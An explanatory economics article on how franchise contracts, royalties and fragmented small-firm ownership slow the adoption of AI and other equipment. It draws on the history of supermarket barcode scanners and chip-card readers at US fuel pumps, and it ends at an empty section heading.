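# How franchising and small-firm ownership affect the spread of AI

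## Why it matters who owns the outlet and who pays

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an industry over time, results from many separate decisions to buy, and industries differ in how many people make them. A supermarket company that owns all its stores can choose a machine once and put it everywhere. Elsewhere, thousands of owners each have to choose. Some are franchisees, who run restaurants, hotels or repair shops under another company's brand. Others are independents, small firms with one or a few sites and no brand owner above them. An industry is fragmented when many small owners hold most of its sites or sales.

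Restaurants and hotels have to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) before it can take drive-thru orders or plan shifts. Forecasts based only on what an AI system can do and what it costs leave out who has to pay for it. How much this matters depends on how the costs and gains are divided between the parties, and in franchising a contract determines most of that division.

### How a franchise works

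A franchise is a contract between a franchisor, the company that owns a brand, and a franchisee, an independent owner who runs one or more outlets under that brand. The franchisor is usually called headquarters. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's guide for prospective buyers, the franchisee pays an initial fee, typically between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand dollars, and then a royalty, which is a percentage of the outlet's weekly or monthly gross income. Headquarters usually collects the royalty even from an outlet that is losing money, because it is based on sales, not profit. Franchisees often pay a further percentage into a shared advertising fund.

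The franchisee gets a known name, training and a ready-made way of doing business, but gives up a good deal of freedom. Headquarters may approve the site, restrict the menu, name the suppliers and demand periodic renovations at the franchisee's expense. Contracts can run for as long as 20 years, and when one ends, headquarters may offer worse terms or decline to renew. A franchisee who loses the contract early will probably lose the whole investment.

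Who buys what varies from brand to brand. About 95% of McDonald's 45,356 restaurants were franchised at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report it files with US regulators. Under its conventional contract, McDonald's owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them, while the franchisee pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor. The franchisee also pays a royalty and rent, both set as a percentage of sales, with a minimum rent, generally for 20 years. In many countries McDonald's uses a different contract, under which the local operator finances everything, including the real estate, and McDonald's collects a royalty. McDonald's sometimes pays part of the cost of projects in franchised restaurants, and it charges franchisees fees to recover part of its technology spending.

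Brian Ellerson, who owns 38 Taco Bells in Florida, had to install digital menu boards because headquarters required them. Wharton Magazine (2024) reported that they cost $20,000 per store, which comes to $760,000 for 38 stores. Ellerson is happy with the boards because staff can change them easily and customers find them brighter. But he had to pay for them, while a franchisor collects royalties on any sales such boards add.

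In a company-run outlet, the brand's owner buys the equipment, pays the staff and keeps whatever the outlet earns. An independent owner also pays for everything and keeps the earnings, but has no headquarters to test the equipment first. A franchisee spends their own money, as an independent does, but follows instructions, as a salaried manager does.

### How many outlets and jobs

Sinha, Cochinwala and Wang (2026), in *2026 Franchising Economic Outlook*, estimate that the United States had 832,521 franchised outlets in 2025 and project 845,009 for 2026. They work for the research firm FRANdata, which produced the count with the industry's trade body, the International Franchise Association. They estimate that the outlets employed about 8.8 million people in 2025 and sold $907 billion of goods and services, more than a third of it in fast food.

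The Census Bureau counted 498,328 franchise establishments in 2017, far fewer than the 821,837 the industry counted in 2024. Growth can explain only part of that gap, though the FTC staff report *Risks to Small Business Success in Franchising* (2024) attributes it to rapid growth. The industry's count has risen by between 1.3% and 2.6% a year since 2022, and even at 2.6% a year the Census figure would have reached only about 596,000 by 2024. The two counts very likely use different definitions, so estimates that multiply a cost per outlet by the number of outlets should use the same count throughout.

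Outlets also outnumber owners. Sinha and colleagues report that 19.3% of franchisees run more than one outlet and that this group holds 58.8% of all locations. If every other franchisee has exactly one outlet, there are about 425,000 franchisees, of whom some 82,000 run an average of six outlets each. So the number of people who must approve a new machine is about half the number of outlets that would use it.

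*Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives the usual figure for small firms, which it defines as independent businesses with fewer than 500 employees. In 2022 Census data, they account for 45.9% of private-sector jobs, or 62.3 million workers. This figure overlaps with the franchise count, since a franchisee with 30 employees is also a small firm. The 500-employee limit is generous. Ellerson employs 1,250 people in 38 restaurants, about 33 in each, so an owner of 15 such restaurants would still be small by this definition. Ellerson is a large business, but also a franchisee who answers to headquarters on menu boards.

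### The S-shaped curve and two explanations of it

The share of owners who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows slowly for some years, then climbs steeply, and levels off near a ceiling.

Hybrid corn is the textbook case. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why American farmers in some areas switched to hybrid seed so much earlier and more completely than in others. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and crop-reporting district:

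share using the technology at time t = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

L is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The slope b sets how fast use rises, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, which determines what Griliches called its origin. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, so a slope of 0.5 means nearly nine years. Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, which returns to the original Department of Agriculture figures, begins "Every economist knows the story of hybrid corn." Much of the variation came from how profitable the new seed was in each place, and Griliches's follow-up in *Science*, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), again traced the geographic differences to profitability.

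One reason even a profitable technology can take years to spread is that owners learn about it at different times. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a model of this sort on twelve innovations in four industries. In the model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation when more of the firms around it have done so, when the innovation is more profitable, and when it requires less investment. If each remaining firm's chance of adopting in a given year is proportional to p, the share of firms that already use the technology, then new adoptions are proportional to p(1 − p), and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest when half the firms have adopted, because early on there are few users to learn from and later there are few firms left to adopt.

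Paul David, an economic historian, took a different view in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, but the wages it saved rose with the acreage, so it paid only above a certain size. In general, if a machine costs F, saves g a year per unit of size (an acre, a hotel room, a shop) and the owner wants the money back within T years, the machine is worth buying only for owners larger than F/(gT). That threshold falls as machines get cheaper or wages rise. A few very large farms adopt first, then the many mid-sized ones, and eventually the small ones, so adoption again follows an S-curve. In this account, small farmers who can't share a machine with a neighbor hold back because it would lose them money, not because they are ignorant or slow.

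Both mechanisms can produce the same curve, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone which is at work, and they call for different remedies. Demonstrations and published results help owners who have not heard of a technology or do not believe it works, but they do little for an owner who has correctly worked out that the business is too small for it to pay off. Ownership matters under both mechanisms, because a company with 500 outlets needs to learn about a technology only once and is large enough to clear almost any size threshold. Even an owner who understands a technology and is large enough to use it may decline because someone else collects part of the gain.

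### One investment, two beneficiaries

Economists call it a split incentive when one party pays for an investment and another receives part of the return. In a franchise, the royalty creates this split, and its size follows from simple algebra.

Let a piece of equipment cost K. It saves C a year in running costs, after any software or maintenance fees, and it adds D a year in sales. The margin m is the part of each added dollar of sales that remains after the food, packaging and other costs that rise with it, before the royalty. The royalty rate is r, and it includes any rent that the franchisee pays as a share of sales. Headquarters may pay a share s of the cost, its capital contribution. Then:

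- franchisee's yearly gain = C + (m − r)D
- headquarters' yearly gain = rD
- franchisee's payback period, in years = (1 − s)K / (C + (m − r)D)

The payback period is how long the investment takes to return the owner's outlay. It is a crude measure because it ignores everything after that, but it makes owners easy to compare.

Suppose a machine costs $200,000 (K), saves $20,000 a year (C) and adds $100,000 a year in sales (D), with a 40 percent margin (m) and a 10 percent royalty (r) on those sales. These numbers and the variations that follow are illustrative and don't describe an actual machine or chain. A single owner, such as a company that runs its own outlets, gains $60,000 a year, made up of $20,000 in savings and $40,000 in margin, and recovers the cost in 3.3 years. A franchisee gains $50,000 a year and needs 4.0 years, because the other $10,000 goes to headquarters, which pays nothing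 toward the machine. If both owners require a payback of 3.5 years or less, only the single owner buys the machine, even though the machine, the building and the customers are the same in both cases.

The size of the gap depends on what the technology does. Hold the total gain at $60,000 a year and change only its source:

| Source of the $60,000 gain | Single owner's payback | Franchisee's payback | Headquarters' yearly gain |
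|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only (C = $60,000, D = $0) | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | $0 |
| Both (C = $20,000, D = $100,000) | 3.3 years | 4.0 years | $10,000 |
| Added sales only (C = $0, D = $150,000) | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | $15,000 |

A franchisee keeps all the savings from a machine that only saves labor, so it has the full incentive to buy one, but headquarters has no direct reason to help pay. Their interests differ most over a machine that only raises sales. If the margin on the added sales, before the royalty, is lower than the royalty rate, the franchisee loses money on every extra order while headquarters earns more. A franchisee might therefore be right to install a scheduling tool promptly and to resist a system that suggests an extra item to each customer.

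Headquarters can close the gap by contributing to the cost. If it pays 12.5%, or $25,000, the franchisee's outlay drops to $175,000 and the payback period to exactly 3.5 years. Headquarters earns an added $10,000 a year in royalties, so it recovers its $25,000 in 2.5 years. It could contribute up to $35,000 and still recover the money within 3.5 years, which leaves some room to negotiate.

The result is general. Suppose both sides require a payback of at most T years. The franchisee needs a contribution of at least K − T(C + (m − r)D), and headquarters will offer up to T × rD. That offer is enough whenever K is no more than T(C + mD), which is also the condition for a single owner to buy. In theory, then, franchising should not stop any purchase that a single owner would make, because the right payment between headquarters and the franchisee can make it worthwhile for both. If franchised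 chains do lag, something must be preventing that payment.

### Why the bargain can still fail

Suppose the franchisee also owes 4% of sales to the advertising fund, which goes to neither side. The franchisee's gain falls to $46,000 a year. Adding headquarters' $10,000 brings their combined gain to $56,000 a year, or $196,000 over 3.5 years, slightly less than the price of the equipment. Unless one of them values the extra advertising, no split of that price would satisfy both.

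Doubt about the gain does more damage. Savings show up on the payroll, but estimating added sales means guessing what customers would otherwise have bought. Suppose headquarters expects $100,000 in added sales and the franchisee expects $50,000. On the franchisee's estimate, the yearly gain is $35,000 and the payback takes 5.7 years, so headquarters would have to contribute $77,500 to shorten it to 3.5 years. Even on its more optimistic forecast, headquarters will contribute no more than $35,000. Waiving the royalty on the added sales would restore the single owner's payback exactly, but nobody can observe those sales because the till records only the total.

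Franchisees also have reasons to discount what headquarters tells them. The FTC invited comments on franchising in 2023 and posted 2,216 of them. Misrepresentation by franchisors, often about sales, revenue or profit, ranked second among the franchisees' concerns. The agency did not verify the comments, and people with grievances are more likely to write in, so the comments show that some franchisees distrust their franchisors but not how many. Valo, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Franchising in the Age of Digitization, Robotics and Automation*, recommend that headquarters test a new system in its own outlets and show franchisees the data. Two of the four authors are lawyers at McDonald's and Domino's, so the advice comes from the franchisors' side. Such a trial puts headquarters' own money at risk, which makes its forecast easier to believe.

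Debt can block a purchase that both sides think is worthwhile. If the franchisee borrows the full $200,000 for five years at 10% interest, the yearly repayments come to about $52,800, more than the $50,000 that the equipment brings in. A single owner with $60,000 coming in could cover them comfortably. The contribution of $25,000 cuts the repayments to about $46,200, which the franchisee could cover, provided that a bank will lend at all. Sinha and colleagues report that lenders tightened their standards in 2025 even as interest rates fell, and expect credit to stay tight in 2026. They also expect franchisees to spend less on remodeling as they move capital toward technology and marketing, so equipment that pays for itself may still be delayed. Headquarters can lend the money itself or negotiate a discount, both of which Valo and colleagues mention as inducements.

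Offering every outlet the same subsidy is expensive when outlets differ. Imagine a chain with 100 franchised outlets. Sixty are busy enough that their owners would buy the equipment without help, and the other forty are like the outlet in the example. Paying $25,000 to each of the forty would cost headquarters $1 million and bring in an extra $400,000 a year in royalties, a payback of 2.5 years. Paying all 100 would cost $2.5 million for the same extra royalties, and the payback would take more than six years. Headquarters could try to pay only the owners who need help, but every owner would then have a reason to appear needy, and headquarters can see an outlet's sales far more clearly than its costs. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, it may reasonably offer nothing, and forty outlets would go without equipment that a single owner of the whole chain would have bought.

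The time left on a franchise contract also affects whether a franchisee recovers an investment. A franchisee with three years left would spend $175,000 and get back $150,000 before the contract expired, plus whatever the used equipment or a sale of the outlet would bring. If a chain's 20-year contracts end at evenly spaced dates, 17.5% of its outlets at any time have less than the three and a half years needed to earn back the full $175,000. With ten-year contracts the share is 35%. A franchisee confident of renewal doesn't face this problem, but trouble over renewal was on the FTC's list of franchisees' twelve main concerns. The end of a contract can also prompt investment, since headquarters may impose new standards as a condition of renewing.

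Even a long contract does not fix all the terms. The concern franchisees raised most often with the FTC was that headquarters unilaterally rewrites the operating manual, which can add costs. One commenter described a compulsory subscription at $700 a month. In the example, an unexpected fee of that size would cut the franchisee's gain by $8,400 a year and lengthen the payback period from 4.0 to 4.8 years. A franchisee who expects such fees will ask headquarters for a larger upfront contribution or wait to invest.

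Headquarters may have a contractual right to order the purchase without bargaining, but that can also be slow. Valo and colleagues describe a three-year dispute in which Wendy's, the hamburger chain, sued DavCo, one of its largest franchisees, to make it upgrade its tills. DavCo refused to do so or to refurbish its restaurants, arguing that the demands were commercially unreasonable and breached the contract. Ordinary rollouts take time as well. The franchisor of Smoothie King, a drinks chain, expects a change across its system to take four to eighteen months.

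### What it costs to decide alone

An independent outlet avoids these disputes. It pays no royalty, so it keeps the whole $60,000 a year, and on the figures so far it should be as willing to buy as a large chain. But it has nobody to share the work of comparing products, checking that the chosen one works with its existing tills and software, and fixing it when it doesn't.

If that work costs $50,000, again an illustrative figure, an independent with one site spends $250,000 and waits 4.2 years to recover it. That is slightly longer than the franchisee's 4.0 years and well beyond the limit of 3.5. A company with 100 sites does the same work once, which adds $500 per site. Its payback is 3.3 years, the same to one decimal place as if the evaluation had been free.

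As with David's reaper, whether to adopt depends on size, here counted in sites rather than acres. An owner with n sites spends $200,000 + $50,000/n on each, and reaches a payback of 3.5 years at five sites. With fewer than five, it is rational to wait, however well informed the owner is. The franchisee's payback of 4.0 years is the same as a single owner's would be if the equipment cost $240,000, so the royalty acts like a 20% surcharge on the machine. The franchisee is worse placed than an independent with two sites, whose payback is 3.75 years, but better placed than an independent with one.

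The evaluation cost, unlike the royalty, can fall without anyone having to agree to it. Sinha and colleagues expect large franchise systems to build their own AI tools and smaller ones to rely on outside software suppliers, nearly all of whom are adding AI to products their customers already use. Such a supplier does some of the work that headquarters does for a chain, testing and integrating the tool once and spreading the cost over many small owners. If that cut the independent's share of the cost from $50,000 to $10,000, its payback period would be exactly 3.5 years, and a single site would be enough.

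## Barcode scanners in supermarkets

Most American supermarkets had no franchisor and paid no royalty, so the spread of checkout scanners can be used to test the effects of firm size and ownership without the split incentives of franchising.

A barcode is a number printed as a pattern of lines. A scanner at the till reads it and the store's computer looks up the price, so the cashier doesn't have to key it in. In the early 1970s a committee of grocery manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers agreed on a single code for the whole trade, the Universal Product Code. Most of the retailers on the committee ran very large chains such as Kroger and A&P, but Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, notes that it also included one independent grocer and one cooperative. In June 1974 a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, made the first sale with a scanner, a pack of Wrigley's gum.

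### What a store paid and what it saved

In 1976 IBM quoted $133,100 for a ten-lane scanning system, and maintenance averaged another $7,000 a year. Supermarket News gives $10,000 for an early scanner, which is roughly the same price per lane if that figure covers a single lane. Basker estimates that the larger stores that bought the early systems paid more than $200,000, or about $300,000 in 1982 prices.

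Scanning equipment cost more relative to sales in smaller stores. Before the launch, the consulting firm McKinsey expected it to cost over $150,000 for a store with $4 million in yearly sales and about $100,000 for a store with half that, which is about a third more per dollar of sales. If both stores saved the same fraction of their sales, the smaller one would take about a third longer to recover its money. The size threshold applies here to each store separately, so a chain of 500 small stores would face the same longer wait in every one.

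To measure the saving, Basker used a list of scanner installations from June 1974 to the end of 1984. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade body, kept the list by regularly phoning scanner makers. Basker matched 3,683 of the stores, about 35% of new installations, to Census records and compared their sales per dollar of payroll in 1972, 1977 and 1982. The comparison group was stores that installed scanners in 1983 or 1984. These stores had no scanner in 1982, but they were more like the earlier buyers than stores that still had none by the end of 1984.

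Scanners raised sales per payroll dollar by about 4.5%, entirely by reducing payroll, with no measurable change in sales. Because scanners only saved labor, a franchisee would have had as much reason as any other owner to buy one.

The 4.5% gain was worth about $36,500 a year in 1982 prices to the average store in the sample. At that rate, scanners costing $300,000 would take 8.2 years to pay for themselves, before maintenance. The gain was only about 2.2% in the first year, perhaps because managers were busy with the installation and cashiers were still learning. Some scanners were not kept long enough to recover their cost. By the end of 1984, owners had upgraded at least a tenth of those installed by the end of 1983. Basker concludes that early scanners probably did not pay for themselves. The estimate is not very informative about the very first scanners, because only 70 of the matched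 stores installed one before 1978.

Grocers had also hoped to stop putting a price sticker on every can. Unions feared job losses and consumer groups feared mistakes at the till, and by 1976 six states, including California and New York, required supermarkets with scanners to keep the stickers. The president of a Michigan chain estimated in 1986 that dropping them would have saved about $25,000 per store a year. Adding that saving to Basker's figure, and ignoring a few years of inflation between the two, shortens the payback period to about 4.9 years. Gerena (2014) writes in *Reading Between the Lines* that some chains put off buying scanners because of the sticker laws and high borrowing costs.

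### Each side waiting for the other

Cashiers still had to key in any product without a barcode, so a store's savings depended on whether its suppliers printed barcodes. Basker could not observe which products carried codes, but packaged goods generally got them before fresh and frozen food. A store that took half its sales from packaged goods gained 1.4% in productivity, compared with 5.7% for one that took 70%. With the average payroll and the same $300,000 cost, scanners would pay for themselves in about 26 years at the first store and 6.5 years at the second. Basker estimates that one more coded product was worth about $28 a year to each store with a scanner, none of which went to the manufacturer that printed the code.

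Manufacturers, meanwhile, had to pay a registration fee of a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000, depending on their revenue. They also had to redesign their labels and in some cases buy better printing equipment, though the codes were useless until shops could read them. McKinsey calculated that the system would pay off once three-quarters of grocery products carried codes and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners. Until then, manufacturers and supermarkets each had good reason to wait for the other. Each group's gain depended on how many members of the other group had joined, which economists call a two-sided network effect.

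Manufacturers adopted barcodes before most supermarkets adopted scanners. By mid-1975 about half of a supermarket's items by volume carried codes, and thirty stores were using scanners. A year later 4,412 manufacturers had registered, and there were 78 scanner installations. For most manufacturers, the code cost far less than a scanner cost a store. They also feared that without a common code each large chain would impose its own. The committee had collected written commitments from top executives before it announced the code in 1971. In 1973, new federal rules on nutrition labels forced many food companies to redesign their packaging anyway.

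This was a kind of split incentive, since manufacturers bore costs and retailers got most of the gain. The industry still overcame it without large payments between the two groups.

Basker and Simcoe (2020), in *Upstream, Downstream*, looked for the network effect in the records of about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. They had no data on which customers had scanners outside the grocery trade, so they tested whether a manufacturer was more likely to register when firms in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shop had registered. A salad-dressing maker and a magazine publisher, for example, both sell to grocers. A difference of one standard deviation in that measure, which is a typical difference, was associated with a doubling of the yearly chance of registering, from 0.34% to 0.67%. The estimate fell by about 30% when they allowed for lasting differences between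 industries. Registrations by nearby firms made no difference, which counts against simple imitation of neighbors. The test is indirect, but the result is what the waiting problem predicts.

They also studied 89,500 food stores between 1974 and 1984. Stores whose mix of goods came from industries with more registered manufacturers were more likely to install scanners, by about 23% for a one-standard-deviation difference. Among stores that had installed a scanner by 1984, the same difference changed the yearly chance of installing one by only about 3%. The availability of codes therefore helps explain which stores had scanners by 1984, but explains little about when they installed them.

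Basker argues that weak profits from scanning slowed the spread of scanners more than the difficulty of coordinating adoption did. The two explanations are hard to separate for the 1970s, because one reason profits were weak was that many products had no code. The 1980s fit Basker's argument better. More than 90% of grocery products had codes by 1980, and by then scanners could read small, wet or damaged ones. Installations sped up from about 1981, but most supermarkets still had no scanner at the end of 1984.

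### How far scanners had spread

By the end of 1984 more than 10,000 stores had installed scanners, and a trade paper put the share of supermarkets at 29% in January 1985, ten and a half years after scanning began. Capps, in *The Revolutionary and Evolutionary Universal Product Code*, gives a higher share, between a third and two-fifths, but of only 20,000 supermarkets, while the trade paper's figure implies a total of roughly 35,000. The 10,000 stores were only about 8% of all grocery stores, including corner shops. Supermarket News puts the share at 70% in about 1986. Either adoption sped up sharply after January 1985 or that figure counts something different.

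Chains were well ahead of independents in adopting scanners. Single-store firms owned only about 13% of the stores in Basker's matched sample. If that share holds for all 10,000 stores with scanners, about 1,300 of them belonged to single-store owners. The 1982 Census counted about 121,000 grocery stores. If single-store owners had half of those, which is a guess, about 2% of their stores had scanners, against 14% of the rest. Much of this gap must be because so many single-store grocers ran shops too small for a scanner to pay for itself.

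Chains installed scanners gradually. Supermarket News describes Kroger and Safeway as aggressive early adopters, but by Basker's count, only about half of Kroger's stores and a third of Safeway's had scanners by the end of 1984.

### Store size, chain membership and local competition

Large chains usually have large stores, and they face less competition in cities they dominate. A simple comparison of chains with independents therefore mixes the effects of chain size, store size and local competition.

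The evidence is clearest on store size. In *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology*, Levin, Levin and Meisel (1987) used proportional hazard models, which estimate how a firm's characteristics affect its chance of adopting at a given time if it has not already adopted. They found that, in the early years, food retailers with larger stores on average installed their first scanner sooner. The pattern is similar in Basker's sample, where the stores that installed scanners between 1974 and 1977 were the largest on average, those that installed them between 1978 and 1982 were smaller, and those that installed them in 1983 and 1984 were smaller still.

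Levin and colleagues found that, among leading firms with large stores, those outside chains adopted scanners sooner in the early years. In Basker's data, too, the earliest stores to adopt belonged on average to smaller chains than later adopters did. One possible reason is that the owner of a single big store can simply decide, whereas a company with hundreds of stores gains more by waiting to see whether the equipment improves. These early independents were not typical, so the result does not show how quickly small grocers adopted scanners.

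Over the whole decade, stores owned by larger firms were more likely to get scanners. Basker and Simcoe estimated each store's chance of getting one up to 1984 and found this pattern among stores with the same number of workers. They read it as a sign that chains save money by installing the same system many times. This is compatible with the result from Levin and colleagues, who studied a firm's first scanner rather than any given store's. After installing its first scanner, a chain still has other stores to equip, while an independent with one store does not.

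In *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion*, Levin, Levin and Meisel (1992) estimated how quickly 63 grocery chains in 32 large cities spread scanners through their stores, and related each chain's speed to conditions in its market. Chains with larger market shares started sooner but spread scanners more slowly from store to store. Chains that started later than their competitors tended to catch up by installing faster. So the date of a big chain's first scanner is a poor guide to when most of its customers would have encountered one.

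The 1987 study found earlier adoption in less concentrated markets, where the leading firms held a smaller share of sales, but the effects of concentration, market share and size all weakened as others adopted scanners. Das's *Vintage Effects and the Diffusion of Time-Saving Technological Innovations* also found that the effect of concentration changed from one generation of scanner to the next, as did the effects of household income and sticker laws. Competition may have sped up early adoption, but it does not explain the whole spread.

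In the first years, stores adopted scanners earlier in cities with less concentrated markets, where sales were divided among more owners. Small store size slowed adoption, so an industry with many owners is slow for that reason only if those owners also have small stores. None of these studies measures how many years a typical independent trailed a chain with stores of the same size, which is the number that would help a forecaster most.

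### Independents that bought scanners and independents that closed

Scanners eventually became nearly universal in supermarkets, but not necessarily because the lagging owners bought them. A technology can also spread by reallocation, meaning that firms that already use it grow or buy others, while firms without it shrink or close. If a town has 100 independent grocers, 30 of them with scanners, and 50 of those without scanners close, the share with scanners rises from 30% to 60% even though no grocer has installed a new one.

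Scanner coverage also rises when sales move from independents to chains. Suppose chains make 60% of grocery sales and have scanners for half of them, while independents make the other 40% and have scanners for a tenth of theirs. Scanners then cover 34% of all sales. Some years later, chains make 75% of sales and scan everything. If independents now scan 80% of their sales, total coverage is 95%. It would have been 92% without the shift to chains, so the shift accounts for 3 points of the 61-point rise. If independents scan only 20%, total coverage is 80%, compared with 68% without the shift, which accounts for 12 points of a 46-point rise. In this invented example, the shift matters more when independents remain far behind chains.

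Most of the increase up to 1984 must have been real purchases, because the Food Marketing Institute was counting installations. Some of those installations still reflected reallocation. Basker and Simcoe point out that installing a scanner usually meant rebuilding the front of the store, so scanners were most likely to go into new stores and old ones due for renovation. When a chain opened a new supermarket with scanners and a nearby independent closed, the count rose by one even though no existing owner had changed equipment.

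Evidence from later years suggests that this route became important. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that virtually all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from stores opening, mostly as chains expanded, and from stores closing, mostly outside chains. But their result covers all of retailing, and Basker notes that they could not use their data to separate the effects of technology from those of management or economies of scale.

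One way scanners themselves could have pushed independents out is by lowering prices. Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, compared grocery prices across cities and over time and estimated that scanners lowered them by at least 1.4% in their first decade. Gerena reports that around 1970 grocers earned less than a penny in after-tax profit on each dollar of sales. At that margin, a shop that matched a 1.4% price cut without cutting its own costs would lose most of its profit.

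Scanners do not explain the whole decline of independent grocers, however. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, traces the shift to larger retailers back to nineteenth-century department stores and then to early chains such as A&P. No study here measures how much of the later spread of scanners came from independents buying them and how much from independents losing sales to chains that had them. The movement of sales to chains probably accounts for a substantial part, but many of those sales would have moved anyway.

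## Chip-card readers at US fuel pumps

Card networks, the companies such as Visa and Mastercard that set the rules for card payments, could penalize merchants, and they used that power to get American shops and fuel stations to replace their card readers. Nobody in the grocery trade could penalize a store for going without a scanner.

Older payment cards hold their data on a magnetic stripe, which thieves copy by hiding a device called a skimmer in a card reader. A chip card produces new data for each payment, which makes it very hard to counterfeit. The chip standard is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

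When someone paid with a counterfeit card, the bank that had issued the real one used to cover the loss. A merchant who bought a chip reader therefore paid for the equipment while the banks got nearly all the savings, an example of a split incentive.

### A penalty with a moving date

In response, the networks decided that from October 1, 2015, an ordinary shop without a chip reader would bear the cost when a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. They charged the shop's bank, which could pass the cost on to the shop. Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* describes the same rule for fuel pumps as a shift in liability, "not a mandate", so a station could keep its old readers and take the risk. Visa offered no discounts on the equipment, but it promised that stations would no longer pay for fraud with lost or stolen cards when the pump had read the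 chip.

Chip payments became standard in shops within a few years. The Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that they rose from under 5% of in-person credit card transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The card networks gave fuel pumps two extra years, until October 2017, and then postponed the date twice. In December 2016 they moved it to October 2020. Krebs on Security (2016) quotes Visa as saying that there was still not enough approved hardware and software, and that some old pumps would have to be removed from the concrete before a station could add chip readers. Visa also said pump fraud was only 1.3% of US payment card fraud, so the banks lost little by waiting.

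In spring 2020 the networks moved the date to mid-April 2021. Visa (2020) cited the health, economic and operational uncertainty of the pandemic. By then the fraud had grown. Mastercard (2020) reported that fuel merchants accounted for 17% of its US in-person fraud losses at the end of 2019. That figure has a different base from Visa's 1.3%, but one would expect an increase once shops had chip readers and pumps did not.

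Two weeks before the new date, trade groups asked for another six months. Convenience Store News' *Industry Groups Request Delay for Outdoor EMV Liability Shift* quotes their warning that thousands of retailers would not be ready. This time the networks did not postpone it, and the rule took effect at pumps on April 16 and 17, 2021, five and a half years after it did in shops.

The stations with the most counterfeit fraud had faced a version of the penalty since 2017. If a station had at least $10,000 of counterfeit fraud in a month, equal to at least 0.2% of its sales, Visa gave it a few months to reduce it and then let the banks reclaim their losses. Stations where fraud exceeded 2% of sales got no grace period.

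### The name on the canopy

Drivers at Shell or Exxon stations are usually buying from a separate business. *Convenience Stores Sell the Most Gas* (2025), from the convenience store trade body NACS, estimates that owners with just one store have 55% of the stores that sell fuel. About 122,000 convenience stores sell fuel, so that is some 67,000 owners. The large oil companies had cut their own share of fuel stores to less than 0.5% by 2017, though some have since begun buying stores again. Five of the large oil companies together have more than 15,000 franchised stores.

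According to NACS Magazine's *Top 100 Convenience Retailers of 2026* (2026), companies with more than 500 stores hold 22.2% of all convenience stores, including those that sell no fuel, while owners with ten or fewer hold 63%.

Oil brands can require their stations to upgrade equipment, much as a franchisor can, but in 2019 they made limited use of that power at the pump. Ten oil companies answered the *EMV Preparedness Survey for the U.S. Convenience and Retail Fueling Industry* (2019) by Conexxus, the industry's technical standards body. Four required their branded stations to have working chip readers outdoors, four required the equipment but let the station decide whether to switch it on, and two had no chip-reader requirement.

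### What one station stood to lose

A station could replace its pumps or fit new readers into the old ones. *When the Chips Are Down* (Soverinsky, 2020) puts the price of a new pump at about $18,000 and a retrofit at 20% to 60% less, or roughly $7,000 to $14,000 per pump. For a typical station with four dispensers, a supplier quoted by NACS estimated about $60,000 for new pumps or $25,000 for a pump manufacturer's retrofit. That supplier sells a cheaper alternative, so it had a reason to quote high, but other estimates are similar. Conexxus's 2021 figure of $7 billion for the whole industry comes to about $57,000 for each of the 122,000 stores.

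In *EMV*, a talk to store owners, Gunderson, Linton and Toth (2019) compared the $55,000 cost of upgrading a single site with the fraud losses it could expect without chip readers, which were $12,860 in 2021 and $31,396 in each of the next six years. On those figures, the upgrade pays for itself in about 2.3 years and saves $146,000 over seven. An owner who borrowed the money at 8% would repay about $10,600 a year, less than the expected loss even in the first year.

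The speakers came from Conexxus, an oil company and a fuel retailer, and wanted their audience to upgrade. Their result depends on a forecast of what other owners would do. Three large card brands had reported $299 million of counterfeit fraud at pumps in 2018, and the speakers projected $451 million for 2020. The projected loss averages only $3,700 for each store that sells fuel, but the speakers expected thieves to move to the stations that still read magnetic stripes, leaving a shrinking number of owners to share the whole loss. Dividing $451 million by their per-site figures suggests that they assumed about 35,000 unconverted stations in 2021 and 14,000 in 2022.

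The table holds total fraud at $451 million and varies the number of stations that share it.

| Stations without chip readers | Yearly loss for each | Payback on $55,000 | Payback on a $25,000 retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122,000 | $3,700 | 14.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Half | $7,400 | 7.4 years | 3.4 years |
| A quarter | $14,800 | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 14,400 | $31,400 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |

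Waiting cost an owner little while no other stations had converted. Each station that converted pushed fraud toward the rest and shortened their payback period. Other firms' adoption raised the loss from staying out, whereas with scanners it raised the gain from joining. The industry was paying $7 billion to avoid $451 million of fraud a year, which would take more than 15 years to pay back unless fraud kept growing. An owner could therefore have good reason to convert even though the whole industry's conversion barely paid for itself in avoided fraud.

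About a quarter of convenience retailers had still not converted their pumps to chip readers in April 2022, according to NACS (2022), an article sponsored by a supplier of pump readers. The third row of the table is therefore a better guide to 2022 than the last row. Losses per station would be even lower if some thieves gave up or turned to online fraud.

Fraud is also more uneven than the averages suggest. A station may go for years without an incident and then lose a large sum at once. Loan repayments are due every month, but preventing fraud brings in no cash to cover them. Linda Toth of Conexxus, one of the three speakers, acknowledged in Digital Transactions' *No Time Like Now* that owners who have seen no fraud find the spending hard to justify.

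### How quickly stations converted

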